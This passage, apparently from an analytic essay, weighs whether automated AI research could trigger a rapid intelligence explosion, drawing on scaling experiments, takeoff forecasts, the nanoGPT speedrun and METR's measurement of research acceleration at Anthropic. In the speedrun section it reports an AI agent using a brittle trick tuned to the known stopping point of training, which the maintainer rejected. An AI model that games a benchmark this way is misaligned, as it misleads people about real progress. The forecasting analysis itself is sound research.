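To explain the gap, the team trained models at many sizes. It compared a modern transformer, a transformer without several improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer. The two transformers had almost the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, so small experiments would have predicted the benefit of those improvements fairly well. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067. At these exponents, every tenfold increase in the modern transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold in very small runs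 and 29-fold in somewhat larger ones. Extrapolation gives about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

At 2023 levels, the switch to the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of the estimated progress on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to reflect a steady flow of new algorithms may therefore have come from using a few old ones at ever larger scale.

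Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as pretraining efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 9,500-fold and 58-fold. A revised version of the paper by Gundlach's team puts the frontier rate at 2.1-fold a year. Its small-scale total of about 76-fold in 11 years is still about 1.5-fold a year.

The returns to research, r, depend on these rates. If research effort tripled every year, efficiency growth of 2.5-fold would imply an r of 0.83, and growth of 1.5-fold an r of 0.37. However, neither rate describes a laboratory whose stock of chips stops growing today. It would keep training at today's frontier scale, where it already has the transformer's full advantage, so its progress would depend on finding new methods. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts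 models, which they assume are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The models' efficiency therefore doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, though it grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs.

The frontier figures are extrapolated from small experiments. The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The 2023 estimates lie about five orders of magnitude beyond those runs. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold, even with the curves pinned to the measured results. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have performed better at large sizes.

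*Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a negligible effect when its statistical model allowed exponents to change over time. But that study compared published models that differed in many ways, in a period when compute and algorithms were improving together. The controlled comparison is better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, though not of how large that advantage has become.

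Newer research suggests that scale may matter even more. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 calculations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, both well above the constant factor of two.

### If training compute stops growing

The usual model of AI progress multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T, so doubling A is as good as doubling T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

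capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 because T is still 10, whereas the usual model would give a hundredfold gain. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400, because the laboratory can use more of the better algorithms it already has. With T fixed, capability can never exceed T squared, however good the algorithms become.

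In this extreme case, automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips could keep discovering excellent methods but have no use for them until more chips arrived. Capability would not explode even if r were far above 1. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has estimated where such a limit would lie.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different reading of the history, in which laboratories looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for ways to get the most out of a fixed amount. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would have that reason, and might find algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

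This seems plausible, but the fact that nobody has tried hard doesn't show that there is much to find. Forethought thinks that scale-dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which is a reason to think an explosion less likely. But each increase in compute may open up a new set of useful algorithms, and the set at a much larger scale could be richer than any so far. An explosion that started after another large expansion of data centres might then go further than one that started today.

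Larger experiments also make good ideas easier to recognise. In Forethought's example, even a badly built transformer with 2026 levels of compute would beat an LSTM perhaps a hundredfold, so a researcher would need little judgement to notice it. At small scale, the benefit of the same idea might be hard to distinguish from that of slightly better settings for the old design. This supports the comparison with experimental science, because better thinking would have to make up for the very weak signal from small tests.

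### What research budgets show about the size of tests

Laboratories know more than outsiders about which small experiments predict large models, so their spending might be informative. Epoch AI estimated that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final runs. Press reports said OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final runs for models released from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

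GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. A run with 60,000 GPUs for 120 days at $2 would cost about $350 million, out of roughly $500 million for all the final runs. The spending figures came from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the end of the year.

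Denain and Wu found similarly low shares of spending on final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's share is the highest of the three companies, at 22.6 percent, but about 40 percent of its final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share drops to about 12 percent. They had suspected that companies behind the frontier would need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

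None of these figures shows how large a typical test was. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs could have paid for nine more sets of runs at full size, or for 9,000 sets at a thousandth of the size, but that money also had to cover synthetic data and unreleased models. A laboratory might spend this much because small tests are unreliable and it needs large ones, or because small tests are useful enough to run in enormous numbers. The Allen Institute's team worked with models of up to 7 billion parameters to prepare one of 32 billion, which suggests that tiny models alone were not enough.

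Changes over time are slightly more informative. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Spending on experiments therefore doesn't have to follow the size of the final run. This is weak evidence against the assumption that useful tests must grow with the largest model, because OpenAI was also moving towards post-training, where tests may be expensive for other reasons.

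### The NanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is useful for studying progress at a fixed small scale. Contestants train a language model to a set loss on eight H100 GPUs, starting from a design with 124 million parameters. By March 2026, a run took 1.43 minutes and cost about 40 cents at $2 per GPU-hour.

METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Together, these records cut the training time 31-fold from 45 minutes. Ideas imported from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Relatively simple changes produced most of the speed-up. For one record, switching to a newly released software library made training 30 percent faster.

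Four records credited an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate and none as a new invention, but noted that four random human records from the same period might look similar. One of the AI systems found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

METR also cites two estimates that computing efficiency has grown 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since the original GPT-2 in 2019. This is close to the small-scale rate of 1.5, although Gundlach produced one of the estimates. Progress has been faster since people began working on the contest seriously. Between January 2025 and April 2026, when more of the ideas were original, training time fell by 57 percent, or roughly twofold a year. This somewhat supports the view that fixed-scale progress was slow partly because few people were trying, although some of the gain came from using the chips better.

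In a July study, METR (2026) estimated how much labour this progress took. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that improved speed by 9.8 percent in total. METR combined their answers with an AI's estimates for the other records and settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1 percent improvement in speed. This figure stayed roughly constant while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which corresponds to a β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

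METR used the figure to calculate each AI agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Six models started from the record of March 2026, with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 and 1 percent faster, respectively. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

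| Human cost of a 1 percent speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the middle figures are small next to the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the whole contest. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, partly because the set-up encouraged agents to keep all the GPUs busy. The human contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on compute across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The comparison with mathematics and software would lead us to expect that bottleneck in a field where a test costs 40 cents.

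Agents have since improved. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps, and cut the step count from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. This 2 percent gain took about 14,000 GPU-hours. In Prime Intellect's later attempts at the same kind of task, Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent of the gap to the human record and Fable 5 closed 82 percent.

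For a laboratory, these gains matter only if they carry over to larger models. The best example of one that did is Muon, an optimiser that a contestant introduced in the third record. According to METR, developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are at least about a thousand times larger than the contest's model. This is good evidence that Muon is useful at that scale, though it doesn't show how much compute Muon saved. Gundlach and colleagues found that two older optimisers had similar scaling exponents, which also suggests that small tests of optimisers can be informative.

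The agents' gains look less likely to carry over to other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different values for the same few settings. One of its tricks stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time only if you know exactly where training will stop. The contest's maintainer rejected this trick as brittle and judged that about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 percent of Opus 4.8's were worth keeping. But the maintainer also told METR that the agents' changes were mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. An agent that finds mainly improvements like these could keep setting records on a small model without making the next large model much better.

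## The same model under both comparisons

The choice of comparison can change a forecast even when everything else stays the same. Suppose AI gives a laboratory 100 times as much thinking, while its compute for experiments stays fixed. Suppose also that thinking and compute have equal weight, and that progress is proportional to research effort (λ = 1).

In the mathematics-and-software setting, σ is 1 and nobody has to wait for results, so research effort rises by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, and progress is 10 times faster. If only ρ changes, from 0 to the −0.4 that comes from factories, the elasticity formula gives a speed-up of 3.9. If only the waiting changes, so that a third of each research cycle is spent waiting for results, the speed-up falls from 10 to 2.5 by Amdahl's law. In the experimental-science setting, both change, and progress is 2.0 times faster.

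Joining the two formulas is a simplification. The calculation treats the elasticity formula as the speed of the working part of the cycle, then adds a wait that never gets shorter. This may count a chip shortage twice, because a laboratory that is short of chips also waits longer for results. The calculation also assumes that researchers need as many cycles as before, though better thinking might let them skip some.

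In their simulations for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. If the stock of chips stops growing, software has to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its usual pace. The speed-up of 2.0 in the experimental-science setting therefore gives only one year of ordinary progress per year, while the mathematics-and-software setting gives five.

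### Whether the first speed-up lasts

With β at 0.4, the pace falls by 24 percent each time efficiency doubles, unless research effort grows. Doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of thinking, and that extra thinking has to raise the pace by at least 32 percent to prevent a slowdown.

The table starts just after the 100-fold increase. In it, r covers only thinking, the only input that grows. The last column assumes software doubled every 90 days before automation, in line with the three months Davidson and Houlden use. They count an improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI.

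| Setting | First speed-up | Gain in pace from doubling thinking again | r for thinking alone | Time for ten more doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, no waiting | 10 | 41% | 1.25 | 67 days |
| ρ = −0.4, no waiting | 3.9 | 9% | 0.34 | 2.2 years |
| σ = 1, waiting a third of the cycle | 2.5 | 5% | 0.21 | 4.0 years |
| ρ = −0.4, waiting a third of the cycle | 2.0 | 3% | 0.12 | 5.3 years |

Progress accelerates only in the first row. The other rows have the same β, so ideas get harder to find at the same rate, but extra thinking soon adds too little to compensate. At the pace before automation, ten doublings would have taken 2.5 years, so the last two rows end up slower than that earlier trend, which depended on growing numbers of staff and chips.

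Progress in the first row would also fade if β were 0.8 instead of 0.4. That would lower r to 0.63, and the ten doublings would take 273 days. Halving r makes the process four times slower, while changing ρ makes it 12 times slower and adding the wait makes it 22 times slower.

These large differences depend on experiments continuing to need as much compute and time as they do now. If lessons from a model of fixed capability remain useful, each doubling of efficiency instead halves the compute and time a test needs. Ten doublings then take 26 days in the first row and 131 days in the last. The gap between the two comparisons shrinks from 29-fold to fivefold, which is just the ratio of their starting speeds. Whether small tests predict large models therefore matters more here than the exact value of σ.

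### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain parameters. The simulations start with AI doing all the research and 900 times as much thinking as before, on fixed chips and with σ at 1. They estimate a probability of about 60 percent that software alone will fit more than three years of AI progress, the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it will fit in more than ten.

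The first speed-up ranges from 2 to 32 in the simulations, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden's separate estimates were mostly higher. Researchers' direct guesses implied that software progress would be about 10 times faster, and their guesses about individual sources of improvement implied it would be 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easy improvements.

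Software accounts for half of progress in the model, so fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and fitting in ten years requires it to improve 20 times as fast. If every simulation kept its initial speed for a year, about 60 percent would reach three years of progress and 17 percent would reach ten. The full model gives 57 and 18 percent. Acceleration, slowdown and the ceiling on software roughly cancel out across the simulations, so the headline forecast largely reflects the guess about the initial speed-up.

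The experimental-science comparison has the most effect on that guess. With ρ at −0.4 and a fixed supply of experiments, even unlimited thinking could raise research effort at most 5.7-fold, just short of the sixfold increase needed. If waiting takes up a third of the cycle, the limit is threefold. Either limit would rule out the outcome that Davidson and Houlden consider more likely than not. Both limits would rise if better algorithms made experiments cheaper and faster.

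The chance of ten years of progress in one depends more on r and the ceiling than the chance of three years in one does. In one version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it takes over completely. The median r is 1.7 instead of 1.2, and the simulation starts further from the limits of software. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changes, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years in one rises to 32 percent. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to the more optimistic parameters. They think an average speed-up above 30 times over a year would require a major change in how AI works.

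### *AI 2027* and research taste

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, describes a much faster takeoff, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. They have since explained that 2027 was their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Their supporting research, according to Davidson and Houlden, allows for compute bottlenecks and still estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress fivefold and a superhuman researcher 417-fold. AI researchers surveyed for it estimated that they would slow down by about 40 percent with a tenth of the compute. With equal weights and λ at 1, the formula predicts a slowdown of 68 percent at σ = 1 and 76 percent at ρ = −0.4, so these researchers thought compute mattered less than either setting assumes. But they were judging a cut in compute,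 and had never worked with 100 times as much thinking.

Most of the difference between 5 and 417 comes from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which has much the same effect as more compute. In the example with ρ at −0.4, 100 times as much thinking raises effort 3.9-fold. If better taste also made every experiment worth ten of today's, effort would rise 24-fold at the same σ.

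*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), from the same team as the scenario, builds a more detailed model around this idea. It has three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers in taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. In the last stage, faster coding helps less and less because compute for experiments is scarce. The fastest simulated takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste keeps speeding up progress without more chips or better coding. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Otherwise the acceleration can fade until the company gets more compute.

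Eli Lifland, a co-author, used the model to estimate a 26 percent chance that the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 43 percent chance that it takes less than three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent to allow for things the model leaves out, including automated chip production and a shift towards research that needs less compute. Davidson's argument against compute bottlenecks also relied on research shifting to alternative routes.

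The result is very sensitive to how fast AI's taste improves, and there is little data on that. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats taste and engineering as one skill. The note gives this as a reason to use the model to predict when automation arrives rather than how fast progress will be afterwards. It says takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

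### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid guessing how thinking and compute combine. They ask how strongly one improvement in AI leads to the next, and reduce the answer to three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor is r. The second is how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable the AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without more staff or chips. If it is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one.

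To put numbers on the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calibration sets r at 1, and Epoch AI's data imply a third factor of about 6.5, meaning that the index rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or by about 4.5 points when it doubles. The condition then becomes:

1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

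The middle factor has to be at least 0.15, because 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Each extra index point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and a 15 percent gain for each point roughly doubles research effort. The threshold thus matches the simplest growth model's assumption that twice the efficiency supplies twice the research.

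To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent and scores 16 points lower. There was no conclusive evidence at that time that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, and the product of the three factors is 0.56.

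The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the product between 0.14 and 0.28. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because labour is only one of its inputs.

But 9 percent is an average over 16 points. If uplift went from 2 to 4 over the last four of them, the recent response would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is probably too weak now for self-sustaining acceleration, but that this could begin soon.

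The first factor is no more certain. With Anson Ho's faster estimate of efficiency growth, r is 2.1 and the required response falls to about 7 percent per point. The reported fourfold uplift would then be enough, with a product of 1.18. But r is lower if research effort has grown faster than the calibration assumes, which may already be happening, given that the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents has risen 100-fold. The third factor also depends on better algorithms raising capability exactly as much as extra training compute does, which may not hold if some algorithms work well only at large scale.

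The two comparisons affect this condition mainly through the middle factor. With σ at 1 and equal weights, a 15 percent rise in research effort requires about 32 percent more thinking. With ρ at −0.4, a laboratory whose thinking has grown 100-fold would need about three and a half times as much thinking for the next index point. An estimate of the response could therefore be accurate for today's laboratories but far too high for one that has automated its research and run short of experiments.

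### How fast the loop turns

The condition above doesn't include the length of a cycle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold in which delay has a separate role. Its reproduction number compares how much an improvement in AI helps the next round of research with how much harder that round has become. When this number is above 1, gains grow from one cycle to the next. More staff or compute can speed up progress without changing the number, so rapid progress alone is not evidence that AI is driving its own improvement.

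In Burtsev's basic model, a long cycle limits how fast gains can grow without lowering the reproduction number. However much research goes on in parallel, the growth rate cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the cycle time. At a reproduction number of 1.5, an initial gain needs at least ten months to double with six-month cycles, and at least 52 days with one-month cycles. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly concludes that capability can go to infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to complete the loop rapidly approaches zero.

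Waiting time could therefore make progress much slower than an explosion, even when the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. But Burtsev also shows that laboratories can reinforce one another. An improvement at one can help a second, whose work then helps the first, so the industry can be above the threshold even when each laboratory is below it.

### When chips are not fixed

A forecast can also change because AI increases the money available for chips. In April 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek published *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a general theory of several feedback loops operating together. In one loop, more capable AI raises income, which can mean a country's output or one company's revenue. That income pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues build on this theory.

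The theory represents the effects as a matrix, in which each entry measures how strongly one input increases the growth of another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds 0.6 percent to the rate at which algorithms improve and 0.5 percent to the rate at which chips accumulate, while a 1 percent increase in chips adds 0.5 percent to the first rate and 0.4 percent to the second. The eigenvalue is then 1.01, so algorithms and chips together can barely sustain an acceleration, though neither could alone.

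Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the contributions of the research loop and the economic loops add up. If the research loop contributes 0.56, as it does with the fourfold uplift, the economic loops have to contribute another 0.44 to reach a total of 1. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly, because these require building factories, power plants and data centres. An acceleration that relies on the economic loops would also not be a software intelligence explosion.

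### The forecasts side by side

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to argue for scepticism. He estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. If r stays at 1 and the response of capability to efficiency stays at 6.5, that corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 index points. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

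| Forecast | Main assumptions | Result | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Superhuman researchers get far more from scarce experiments | Automated coding to superintelligence within 2027 | Mathematics and software |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Fixed chips, σ = 1, first speed-up of 2 to 32, r of 0.4 to 3.6 | About 60% for over 3 years of progress in under 1, about 20% for over 10 | Mathematics and software, with compute given half the weight |
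| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* | Experiment compute is scarce, taste improves, chips can grow | Lifland: 30% for automated coding to superintelligence in under 1 year, 60% in under 3 | Depends on taste |
| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, April 2026 | Algorithms, chips and data reinforce one another | Acceleration if the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1 | Either |
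| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | r = 1, fourfold uplift over 16 index points | Research loop at 0.56 of the threshold, and rising | Either |
| Naam, September 2026 | Same model, weaker loop | Loop 5 to 10 times too weak | Experimental science |

Davidson and Houlden describe what happens after full automation, whereas Cunningham et al. and Naam describe the loop as it is now, so their results do not directly conflict. A loop could be five times too weak in 2026 and still become strong enough once AI does all the research.

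For the first year after automation, the forecast depends most on the size of the first speed-up, which depends mainly on σ and waiting time. Over a longer period, more depends on whether better algorithms also mean that informative experiments need less compute and time. If they do, both comparisons lead to acceleration in the worked example. If they don't, a thousandfold gain that takes 67 days under one comparison takes more than five years under the other.

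### Narrow and broad acceleration

Even a strong loop might improve only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could rapidly get better at optimising training code, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check.

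Broad capabilities will accelerate as well only if improvements in algorithms keep carrying over to them. If each doubling of efficiency makes the next one come 5 percent faster but adds 10 percent less to broad capability than the last, broad progress slows by about 5 percent per doubling. This could happen if methods such as scaling are enough to make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, but other skills need hard-to-collect data.

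Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. The mathematics-and-software comparison could therefore be right about AI research and still be a poor guide to how soon AI transforms medicine or manufacturing. But a narrow system might discover a method that lets AI learn new tasks from very few examples, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

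### Disagreements with other causes

The AI 2027 team has changed its forecast dates several times for reasons unrelated to the reference class. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model did, mainly because the team modelled the effect of partly automated research differently. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75 percent.

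By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had also changed how they predict coding automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knew what length of task AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, so they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up those programmers. In November, after METR published a new estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, the author who expected it soonest had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

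Some of the dispute is about what benchmarks measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths forecasters infer from benchmarks. The inferred lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and those in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times too long for both. If Naam is right, full automation is further away than the benchmarks suggest, but the comparison doesn't show whether ideas, chips or waiting would limit progress once full automation arrived.

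Forecasters also answer different questions. In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median skilled general forecaster gave 8 percent. Those figures include the chance that automation comes later or not at all, so they can't be compared with Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent, which assumes full automation.

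Politics could slow progress under either comparison. Cunningham and colleagues point out that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Limiting new data centres would weaken the economic loops, but a software intelligence explosion needs no new chips, so a government would have to restrict the research itself to stop one.

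## What the measured speed-up at Anthropic shows

Most of these forecasts depend on a guess about how much AI speeds up research. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records to estimate this speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the closest thing so far to an outside measurement of the feedback loop at a leading laboratory.

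### Eleven weeks of access

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

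The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

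Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence behind its conclusions. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the information an outsider would most want when choosing between the two comparisons.

### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

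The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. This agreement is only modest support, because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

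A doubling can also happen without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, which showed none, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. A new training method that works well on checkable tasks can therefore double the pace on a benchmark index, whether people or AI discover it.

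METR also attributes only part of the increase to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Taken at face value, this counts against forecasters who expect the need to run experiments to halt the acceleration soon. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found that researchers needed fewer experiments or that the company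 expected plenty of chips.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra infers from the doubled pace how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. They must improve 2.5 times as fast if they normally account for two-thirds of progress, and 3 times as fast if they account for half. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as the likely figure, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

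Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If compute is unchanged, increasing progress 2 to 3 times then requires increasing labour by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10. The estimate refers to how many times faster each researcher works, and making every researcher ten times faster would help much more than having ten times as many researchers.

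The squaring step assumes that σ is 1, as in the mathematics-and-software setting. With ρ at −0.4, the value borrowed from factories, the same step gives a different answer:

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed at σ = 1 | Labour needed at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 2.5 | 6 times | 11 times |
| 3 | 9 times | 22 times |

Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12. This is just inside the range of 11 to 22. It is a little above the range of 6 to 9, but Cotra's allowance for harder discoveries would raise that range, so the figure fits both comparisons.

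Allowing for discoveries becoming harder would separate them more clearly. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, β is 0.4, and progress has run at 2.5 times its usual pace for six months. Further improvements are then about 1.4 times as hard to find as they would have been at the usual pace. Sustaining the faster pace takes about 12 times the labour at σ = 1, but about 47 times at ρ = −0.4. A doubled pace that lasts for another year or two, with no extra research compute, would therefore be much better evidence for the mathematics-and-software comparison than the doubling itself.

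### What a twelvefold uplift means

The figure of 12 is a poor basis for choosing between them because it comes from informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options.

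People also tend to report how much faster they work, which isn't the same as how much more valuable their work is. In the METR (2026) survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but a median gain of 3 times in speed. Someone who uses AI to build a polished web page for tracking experiments may finish it 20 times faster but barely advance the research.

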